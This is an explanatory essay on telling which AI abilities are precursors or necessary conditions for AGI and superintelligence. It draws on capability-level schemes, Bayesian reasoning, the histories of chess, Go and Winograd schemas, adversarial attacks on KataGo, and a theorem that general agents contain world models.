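# Precursors and necessary conditions: how to tell which AI abilities lead toward general intelligence and superintelligence

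## What it means for an ability to be on the path to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Narrow superhuman performance means better-than-human results in one domain by a system that may be weak everywhere else. For example, the program Stockfish plays chess better than any person alive but can do nothing else, so it is neither AGI nor superintelligence.

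The term AGI grew popular out of an argument about whether new AI abilities bring general intelligence any closer. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's rise to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Some researchers felt that their colleagues were training computers to master single tasks and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's work. She points out that many of the "narrow" goals, such as game playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

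Both camps could be right. Chess mastery may not be part of what makes a system general, but work on chess may still have contributed to progress toward AGI. To separate these two claims, we need a definition of AGI and a few terms for the ways an ability can relate to it.

### Performance and generality

The most cited scheme comes from Google DeepMind. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) sort systems by performance (depth), which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The placements below are theirs, and they call them approximate. The general column reflects the systems of 2023.

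| Level | Standard | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing piecework through a computer (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
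| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upward, the levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches over *most* tasks, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at some things and still rank as Competent. Morris and colleagues regard Competent as the level that best covers existing definitions of AGI, and it is the closest match to "nearly all cognitive tasks".

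AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, sits at the very top of the narrow column. A system can evidently climb the whole performance axis without moving along the other one. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, makes the same point with pocket calculators, which he describes as superhuman but narrow. (Morris and colleagues don't count a calculator as AI at all.)

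The scheme is coarser on generality than on performance, because it classes systems only as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five grades of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. One grade requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. An ability that took a system from three domains to ten would be large progress on the five-grade scale, but might not move the system from narrow to general in the two-category scheme.

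Definitions of superintelligence also differ in how much they require. Morris and colleagues define it as outperforming every individual human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, requires a system to outperform large groups of experts. At a minimum, the system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The paper explicitly excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. The ability to organize very long projects seems much more likely to be necessary under this definition than under one that only requires beating one person at a time.

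The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" in a different sense. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write it wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the new term for now covers the same technologies as the old statutory one.

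### Different definitions, different requirements

Morris and colleagues compare nine definitions of AGI or something close to it, and the abilities a system would need differ from one definition to the next.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks as a gauge of AGI. One is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a body and some dexterity. Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, asks only for the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which excludes physical tasks such as cooking. According to Mitchell, physical tasks were dropped from common definitions once it had become obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If she is right, dexterity stopped being a requirement because it was hard, and nobody had to show that general intelligence is possible without it.

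Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must be able to learn. For the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, an AGI is a system that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, so learning is nearly the whole requirement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Read literally, this would include a system that had every job skill built in and never learned another. Morris and colleagues doubt that anyone could build such a system, since developers cannot optimize it in advance for every possible use, so they treat the ability to learn new skills as essential. This is an argument about feasibility, and it does not make learning part of OpenAI's definition. That definition also requires artistic creativity or emotional intelligence only to the extent that people pay for them.

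Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig hold that generality is the key property of AGI and that the language models of 2023 were already general enough. If they are right, no later ability can be a step toward AGI, because AGI already existed. Morris and colleagues reply that a system that can attempt mathematics but doesn't reliably get it right does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI. The dispute has continued as models have improved. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that after OpenAI's president suggested in September 2026 that AGI might date from the new GPT-6 Astra, the research firm Forrester classed the model as an early competent AGI, while the AGI Society found the published evidence insufficient.

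Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expect a very high percentage, but probably not 100%. If the threshold is below 100%, no single task is necessary, since a system could fail any one of them and still qualify. Yet they also write that, to show that a system is *not* an AGI, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The two statements are compatible if we distinguish tasks from the abilities behind them. A system that failed at crosswords could still qualify, but one that retained nothing from one hour to the next would fail a large share of all tasks. Necessary conditions for AGI are therefore more likely to be broad abilities, such as memory or learning, than particular feats.

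Some authors conclude that AGI is too vaguely defined to be a useful target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a system that cannot fold clothes could fail to count as AGI and still be a national security concern. It recommends watching three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. That is sensible advice for policy, but anyone who wants warning before an AI can do autonomous research still has to know which abilities come first.

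### Necessary conditions, precursors and by-products

An ability is a *necessary condition* for AGI if every AGI must have it, and a *sufficient condition* if any system that has it must be an AGI. Plausible sufficient conditions are rare. Marcus's five tasks include understanding a film and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, but Morris and colleagues say it is unclear whether passing all five would be sufficient for AGI.

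A *precursor* is an ability whose arrival makes later, more general abilities more likely or easier to reach. A necessary ability is one the finished system must have, whereas a precursor can disappear after it has helped later abilities develop. A *mere by-product* is a side effect of progress that doesn't contribute to further progress. A language model's ability to write mock-Shakespearean English is plausibly one.

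Necessity and precursorship are independent of each other, which gives four combinations. The examples concern AGI, not superintelligence.

| | Precursor | Not a precursor |
|---|---|---|
| **Necessary** | learning new skills (disputed) | arithmetic |
| **Not necessary** | superhuman game playing (disputed) | protein structure prediction |

The ability to learn new skills belongs in the first cell if Morris and colleagues are right that generality requires it and that acquiring it may speed up progress toward the next level. OpenAI's charter differs from them on the first claim, and the second is a conjecture.

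Arithmetic is the clearest case. An AGI that could not add would fail at bookkeeping, cooking from a recipe and most of science. But calculators have had the ability for decades, and the engineers who gave it to them came no nearer to a machine that could hold a conversation. (Every neural network runs on machine arithmetic, of course. That is a fact about the hardware; a language model can run on billions of multiplications and still get a sum wrong.)

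An AGI would have to play games about as well as people do, but it would not have to beat the world champion. Superhuman play may still have been a precursor, depending on how much of the later progress one credits to the work on games. Bryson credits some of it to that work, but a skeptic could answer that the methods would have been developed anyway, and the history alone is not enough to tell who is right.

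People typically can't predict protein structures, so an AGI could lack this ability, and there is no obvious route from AlphaFold to a more general system. But the ability does count toward superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define as requiring superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. Predicting protein structures is surely one of those tasks. Superhuman chess ability counts toward superintelligence for the same reason.

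The AI governance term "precursory capability" can cause confusion here. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) uses it for a "but for" skill, one without which a certain action is impossible, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) uses it the same way. In the vocabulary above, such a skill is a necessary condition, usually for a particular dangerous ability rather than for AGI.

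### How much evidence an ability provides

Meeting a necessary condition for AGI is often very weak evidence that AGI is close. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, shows why.

Here, "near" means that AGI will exist within, say, five years. The example starts from a 10% chance that AGI is near, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The rule also requires the probability that the ability would exist by now if AGI were near, and the probability that it would exist by now if AGI were not.

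P(near | ability) = P(ability | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(ability | near) × P(near) + P(ability | not near) × P(not near)]

Suppose we start with a 10% estimate that AGI is near, and an ability is certain to be present if AGI is near and 90% likely to be present if it is not. By Bayes' rule, observing the ability changes the estimate to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90), or about 11%. The estimate rises by only about one percentage point, even though the ability is always present when AGI is near.

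Suppose instead that an ability is 80% likely if AGI is near and 10% likely if it is not. The numerator is 0.08, the denominator is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, and the chance that AGI is near rises from 10% to 47%, even though the ability need not be a necessary condition. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is about 1.1 in the first case and 8 in the second. A by-product with a ratio of 8 would be as good a sign as a precursor with the same ratio, even though the by-product does not help cause AGI.

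However, a by-product becomes a weaker sign of AGI if developers start to train for it directly, because it will then appear whether or not AGI is near. The probability of seeing it when AGI is not near rises, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1. Mitchell similarly objects to giving AI systems the bar exam, because a human who passes can usually do many other things lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to.

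A system that lacks a truly necessary ability is not an AGI, however well it does on everything else, but it may still be close to AGI because the missing ability might arrive next year. Suppose the ability tends to come late, so that it would still be missing in 60% of the cases where AGI is near and in 90% of the cases where it is not. Its absence then lowers the chance that AGI is near only slightly, from 10% to about 7%. Absence is strong evidence that AGI is far off only for abilities that one would expect to appear early.

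A long list of impressive results can be much weaker evidence than it seems, depending on how far the results share a cause. Two independent abilities, each with a likelihood ratio of 8, would raise the probability from 10% to 88%. But if the second test only measures the first ability under another name, the probability should stay at 47%, the figure for the first ability alone.

The hard part is estimating the likelihoods, because nobody has seen AGI arrive even once, let alone often enough to count which abilities preceded it. The estimates therefore have to rest on indirect evidence. Some of it comes from analyzing which tasks seem to require general intelligence, what any general agent must be able to do, how to combine scores on those abilities, and which abilities depend on others. The rest comes from measuring whether abilities rise together across models, whether gains in mathematics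 carry over to other work, how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

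## Judging by tasks that seem to require general intelligence

A common way to judge how close machines are to general intelligence is to pick a task that people can do only by thinking hard, and then see whether a machine can do it. The reasoning has three steps:

1. People need general intelligence to do a certain task.
2. A machine now does the task.
3. Therefore the machine has general intelligence, or is close to having it.

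Step 1 is a claim about people, but the conclusion follows only if *anything* that did the task would need general intelligence, which those who argue this way rarely show. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, identifies the mistake as affirming the consequent. A system with general intelligence would pass the test, and this system passed, but it may have passed for some other reason. It could have got the same score with a test-general method, which would work on many other problems, or a test-specific one, which works only on this test.

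One of Roitblat's puzzles illustrates the difference. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two opposite corners are cut off. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each color, while the missing corners are the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. On a larger board the computer would have to start again, but the coloring argument would still work immediately. Since both methods give the right answer on the original board, we would have to change the board to find out which one a system used.

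An argument that fails as a proof can still provide evidence, and how much depends on how likely a narrower method was to succeed. But people tend to estimate that likelihood by trying to think of a narrower method, and when they can't, they conclude that there isn't one. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's AI laboratory, criticized this reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus, a philosopher who doubted that digital computers could ever be intelligent, had in Papert's view taken his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. AI enthusiasts make the same mistake when they assume that only a general intelligence could play great chess.

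How hard people find a task is a poor guide too. In 1958, John McCarthy wrote in *Programs with Common Sense* that programmers were making interesting progress on problems that demand high intelligence from people, but not on simple verbal reasoning that almost anyone can do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, so people do them without effort and underrate them, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent addition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that some AI systems do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which would be very strange in a person. A machine that manages a hard task, such as the bar exam, may still fail at easier ones.

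### Chess

According to Dr. Dobb's, Western societies traditionally regarded chess as the height of intellectual skill, and the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and John McCarthy both called it the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that early geneticists studied. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Simon had predicted in 1957, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

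In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Garry Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people. He thought that was impossible, which implied that no computer would beat the champion. The logic was valid, but the premise was false, because IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 and could do none of those other things.

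Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It generated the legal moves in the current position, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. An evaluation function scored the positions at the end of each line, and the program worked backward from the scores, assuming that each side would always choose the move that was best for it. Hoane and Hsu (2001), two of its builders, list several reasons for the win:

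- a chess search engine on a single chip
- many such chips working in parallel
- extensions that searched selected lines more deeply
- a complex evaluation function
- a database of grandmaster games

According to Hsu (1999), *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Deep Blue had 480 custom chips, which supplied most of its computing power. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. Its designers took evaluation terms from chess books and added others to cover known weaknesses of chess computers. In the opening, the program gave bonuses to moves that grandmasters had often played.

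Almost none of this was useful for other tasks. The chips contained the rules of chess and human judgments about chess positions, which would not help with checkers or medical diagnosis. Searching ahead is a more general idea, but it requires a complete description of the current state, a list of legal moves and a clear definition of winning. Roitblat points out that chess has all of these, while for most real problems people must first impose that structure. Search also becomes impractical when there are too many options, and McCarthy noted that chess programs depend on the limited effective branching of the move tree.

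Before the match, Scientific American had suggested that a successful chess machine would show either that thinking can be modeled or that chess does not involve thinking. A third possibility is that people need to think to play chess because they cannot examine 200 million positions per second, but a machine with that speed can play well without thinking.

### Go

This approach seemed much less likely to work for Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. Nobody had written a good evaluation function for Go either, since all the stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern they form. Many people thought that strong play would require something like human intuition.

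In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Like Deep Blue, it used search, but neural networks did the work that people had done by hand for Deep Blue. One network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and another estimated who was winning. They learned from records of human games and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

Its successor AlphaZero started with random play and no human games, only the rules, and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using the same algorithm for each. MuZero learned its own model of how actions change the game, so it could search without a copy of the rules and could learn Atari video games as well. Each program needed less from people than the one before and covered at least as many games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues,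 2024) credits Go with motivating the development of both algorithms.

These programs clearly did not have general intelligence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a superhuman Go player at least understands Go. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it.

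The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against versions that searched more.

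The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It steered the game into positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the patched version and found a completely different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

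| Positions KataGo searched per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

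The adversary is such a poor Go player that amateurs beat it. In games that KataGo loses to the ring attack, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

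KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary then won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defenses. The first continued the developer's own approach for longer. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

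The second defense was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

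The third defense changed the type of neural network. Convolutional networks analyze the board in small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suspected that they therefore learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. To test this, the researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack when searching 65,536 positions per move. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake.

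Any professional Go player can tell when a ring of stones is in danger, and even amateurs learn this easily. KataGo became stronger than any professional without learning it. Superhuman performance therefore doesn't show that a system has the concepts a person would need to perform as well, even in a domain as narrow as Go.

KataGo still beats professionals who play normally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Human champions may also have blind spots, but nobody can look for them by training an adversary over many thousands of games against a frozen copy of a champion.

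### Language and "AI-complete" problems

Language has no board and no fixed list of moves, so it seemed a better test than games. In the 1980s researchers began to call some problems *AI-complete*, meaning that solving any one of them would require solving AI as a whole. The name is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that every problem in a large class called NP can be quickly translated into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved anything similar for AI-complete problems, so the label rests on researchers' judgment that no narrower method would solve them.

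Translation was an early candidate. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for his toy box. To see that "pen" means an enclosure here, a translator has to know that a toy box is too large to fit inside a writing pen. Because almost any fact about the world could matter to some sentence, Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation would require a universal encyclopedia. Useful translation software arrived without anything close to AGI, though he may well be right about perfect translation of every possible text. A task with no limits may be AI-complete even though every finite test of it can be passed without general intelligence.

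The computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to build a test without shortcuts. His Winograd schema challenge, proposed in 2011, uses pairs of sentences. One sentence is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," and the test asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, though the grammar stays the same. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who had used an example of this kind in the early 1970s. Levesque's strongest claim was that anything able to answer a series of these questions would very probably be thinking in the full sense that we usually reserve for people.

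In a 2016 competition, the best specialized program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not far above chance. Progress came from language models, which developers train on large amounts of general text to predict missing or upcoming words. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71% in 2019 on the standard set of 273 questions. Another language model, RoBERTa, reached 90% that year after additional training on WinoGrande, a large collection of similar questions. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% in 2020 with no additional training on the task.

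GPT-3's score on Winograd schemas is stronger evidence of general ability than the same score from a program built only to resolve pronouns. Such a program could have used a method that works only on that task, as Deep Blue did for chess. GPT-3's success is harder to explain that way, because nobody had designed it for Winograd schemas and it used the same network to translate, answer factual questions and write short articles.

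The evidence has weaknesses, though. RoBERTa scored 90% after training on the same kind of question. OpenAI found 132 of the 273 schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format, although the score fell by only 2.6% on the questions that appeared to be absent from that data. GPT-3 also did much worse on WinoGrande, which was filtered to remove questions that a model could answer from word associations. It got 70% right with no examples and 78% with some, while people get about 94%. If GPT-3 resolved pronouns by understanding the situation, its score should not depend so heavily on how the questions were selected.

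The range of other tasks GPT-3 could do was better evidence of its breadth than its score on Levesque's Winograd test. A Winograd score adds to that evidence only to the extent that it measures something the other tasks miss. This is hard to ensure with a fixed set of published questions, so some later tests, such as the ARC puzzles, use unfamiliar problems.

### The first-step fallacy

People often describe a narrow success as a first step toward general intelligence. Bar-Hillel called this reasoning the *first-step fallacy*. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes him telling AI researchers that the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well.

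Self-driving cars illustrate Bar-Hillel's point. Mitchell recalls that in the 2010s newspapers and manufacturers expected them to be common by 2020, and none of those predictions came true. Driverless taxis later began carrying passengers in some cities. The early progress had been in the right direction, but much more work remained than people had thought.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that to call something even an easy first step, you need a reason to believe that more steps like it could eventually reach the goal, and that the steps may even lead away from it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

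Dreyfus's evidence was the record of programs from the early 1960s. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT solved algebra problems written in English, and Bobrow called it a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Its model of meaning consisted of equality and five arithmetic functions, and a problem had to use exactly the same phrase each time it referred to the same quantity. Thomas Evans's program solved the geometric analogy puzzles found in intelligence tests about as well as an average tenth grader. Dreyfus observed that seven years after both programs were finished, nobody had produced the more general programs that were supposed to follow.

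In 2021, Mitchell called it a fallacy to believe that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps toward more general AI. Like Dreyfus, she saw common sense as the unexpected obstacle on that supposed continuum.

GPT-3 differs from Deep Blue by Dreyfus's own criterion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text. A user could then write a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and add a fourth English word alone. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. This is called *few-shot learning*, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Earlier language systems typically needed separate training for every task.

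Few-shot learning also improved as models grew. With examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost without error, while a 13-billion-parameter version was right only about half the time. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically to add. Making the model bigger had widened what a single system could do, which was a reason to expect more from making models bigger still, whereas Dreyfus had found no reason to expect more from extending STUDENT.

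The techniques from Go also passed his test. DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game. Its program AlphaTensor, which builds on AlphaZero, found methods better than the best known for some matrix sizes. AlphaDev used a similar approach to find faster sorting routines, which engineers then added to a standard C++ library. DeepMind also used MuZero to compress online video more efficiently and applied AlphaZero's approach to the search for formal mathematical proofs.

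A critic could answer that these successes don't show progress toward general intelligence. Few-shot learning extended language models to many tasks rather than nearly all of them, and multiplying matrices is as well defined a problem as chess. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something fundamental was missing. The successes don't settle that question, but they do refute the stronger suggestion that work on narrow tasks never brings more general systems closer.

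### Abilities that lead on and methods that lead on

Much of the disagreement about what counts as a first step toward general intelligence comes from confusing an ability with the method behind it. An ability is a first step if a system can use it to do or learn other things, while a method is a first step if developers can use it to give systems other abilities.

The method used to train AlphaZero to play Go also worked for chess, shogi and matrix multiplication, but the ability to play Go did not help with chess, for which DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch. With GPT-3, the method carried over to other tasks and so, to some extent, did the ability, because the same trained network that could continue ordinary text could also pick up a new task from examples.

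Superhuman game playing itself was probably not a precursor to more general AI, but the methods that researchers developed for it were, unless they would have found the same methods anyway.

Chess shows the difference most clearly, because two very different methods produced the same ability. Machines already played superhuman chess when AlphaZero mastered it, twenty years after Deep Blue's win, so the result added almost nothing to the evidence about what machines could do. But it was valuable evidence about methods, because AlphaZero had learned the game without hand-written chess knowledge and with an algorithm that also worked for Go.

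One practical way to assess a method is to ask how much new work people must do for each additional task. Adapting Deep Blue to another game would have required new chips and a new evaluation function. AlphaZero needed the rules of the new game, a way to represent its board and another round of training. For tasks it was able to do, GPT-3 needed a few lines of text.

Roitblat instead lists everything that people contribute to a language model, including the training data, the network's design and the prompt, and concludes that the model itself only adjusts its parameters. But people supply most of those things once for all tasks, and generality depends on how much they have to supply again when the task changes.

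This test is much better at recognizing a method that leads to more general ones than at ruling one out. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, was an early form of the deep neural networks in AlphaGo and GPT-3, but it first looked like a clear case of the first-step fallacy. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, that the US Navy expected the perceptron to be the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. It looked like a fallacy even more so after Marvin Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 how limited the problems were that perceptrons could solve. Deep neural networks became practical only around 2010, with much larger datasets, faster chips and better training methods. Dreyfus judged STUDENT and Evans's program after seven years without a more general successor, and that would have been far too short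 a time to judge the perceptron.

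## Working out which abilities a general agent must have

Researchers have two main ways to find out which abilities general intelligence requires. They can prove that no agent could achieve a wide range of goals without a certain ability, or they can study people, who are generally intelligent, and list the abilities they use. A machine that plays superhuman chess without being generally intelligent can't answer this question, because it shows only that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

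### The world-model theorem

The most developed proof concerns *world models*, which predict what state the environment will be in after an agent takes a given action. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good at a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, whether or not its designers intended it to. So such agents can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that intelligent agents could do without a world model because the world is its own best model and an agent can simply react to what it senses.

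The theorem describes an environment by its states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state completely.
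- The agent doesn't choose at random.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues then define what it means for an agent to be good at these goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a *regret bound*, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

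P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The bound concerns only the agent's performance, so the theorem applies to any design and any training method.

The proof extracts the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's behavior. The observer has the robot choose between two goals, which both involve pushing the door ten times and closing it whenever it opens. The first goal requires the door to open at most r times, and the second requires it to open more than r times. The robot must first move left for the first goal or right for the second, so its first move reveals its choice.

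The robot should choose "more than 2" if r is 2, since that is almost certain to happen, and "at most 9" if r is 9. A good agent has to switch somewhere in between. The best possible agent switches at r = 7, because the chance of at most 6 openings is 35% and the chance of at most 7 is 62%. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can work out that each push succeeds with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the range narrows to about 0.694 to 0.704. The observer can reconstruct the whole environment, without looking inside the robot, by repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state.

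An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. The theorem limits the error as follows:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, where P is 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals (n) | Agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best (δ = 0.1) | Agent succeeds at least 10% as often as the best (δ = 0.9) |
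|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must contain a fairly accurate world model if its success rate does not drop much on very long goals. For near-optimal agents, the model's error falls faster than the table suggests, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries, an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101 could misestimate its probability by almost five times the true value. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still know very little about rare accidents.

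The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the robot must open the door with a single action, either pushing or pulling. It needs to know only which works more often. It would push if pushing worked 90% of the time and pulling 80%, but also if the figures were 20% and 10%, so we cannot usefully bound either probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for one-step goals in general, so even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model.

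They also tested the extraction method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's regret bound, but the average error of the extracted models still fell with goal length at about the rate the theorem would predict.

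### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that the information in a world model must be present in the agent's behavior. It doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan, or how to build an agent that has it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and then trains a language model specifically to predict how software environments will respond. This may well be a good way to improve agents, but the theorem would still hold if every successful agent acquired its world model as a side effect of ordinary training.

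Having a world model isn't sufficient either. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly how each move will change the board, but most of them play badly. Deep Blue had this knowledge too and could only play chess. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can in principle support good decisions for any well-defined goal, but the agent still has to find those decisions, and the search may take far too long.

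The proof also uses peculiar goals. Asking a robot whether a door will open more than 70 times in 100 is very close to asking for the probability directly, and a person can use doors competently without knowing that probability. Since AGI only has to match people, it may need a world model no more accurate than a person's, which is a much weaker requirement than the theorem's formula suggests for long goals. In the theorem's favor, the proof uses only a small set of goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets would work.

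Real agents rarely see their whole environment, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. An agent that randomizes must still have a world model if δ is below one half. If δ is above one half, the agent could choose between the two goals by flipping a coin each time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

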